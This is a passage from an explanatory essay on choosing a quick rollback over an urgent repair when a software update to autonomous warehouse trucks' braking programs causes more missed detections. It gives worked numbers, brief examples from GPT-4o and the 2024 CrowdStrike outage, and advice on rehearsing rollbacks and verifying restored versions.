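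The main alternative to a rollback is an urgent repair. A repair can keep the new version's improvements, but it is also an untested change written under pressure. Suppose an update makes the fleet miss 5 people a day instead of 1. A rollback that takes a day would allow 4 extra misses, while a repair that takes the usual two weeks to prepare and test would allow 56. Slowing the trucks would prevent most of the harm in either case, but the company can tolerate one day at walking pace more easily than 14. The company should generally roll back first and repair afterward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, unless the old version has a worse fault.

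A rollback also has to work when the update has broken the system. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed in 2024 could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Each truck should therefore keep the previous version of its braking program on board and be able to load it even if the new version will not start.

The warehouse company can rehearse going back on a test truck before every release and at one whole site every few months, including once on a night shift. The supervisor should get no warning and use only the instructions and passwords available on an ordinary night. The company should measure the time from her decision to go back until the last truck confirms the checksum of the restored version. Some trucks will be switched off or out of wireless range, so counting only the trucks that respond would make the process look faster than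 it is. Any truck that has not confirmed its version should stay at walking pace.
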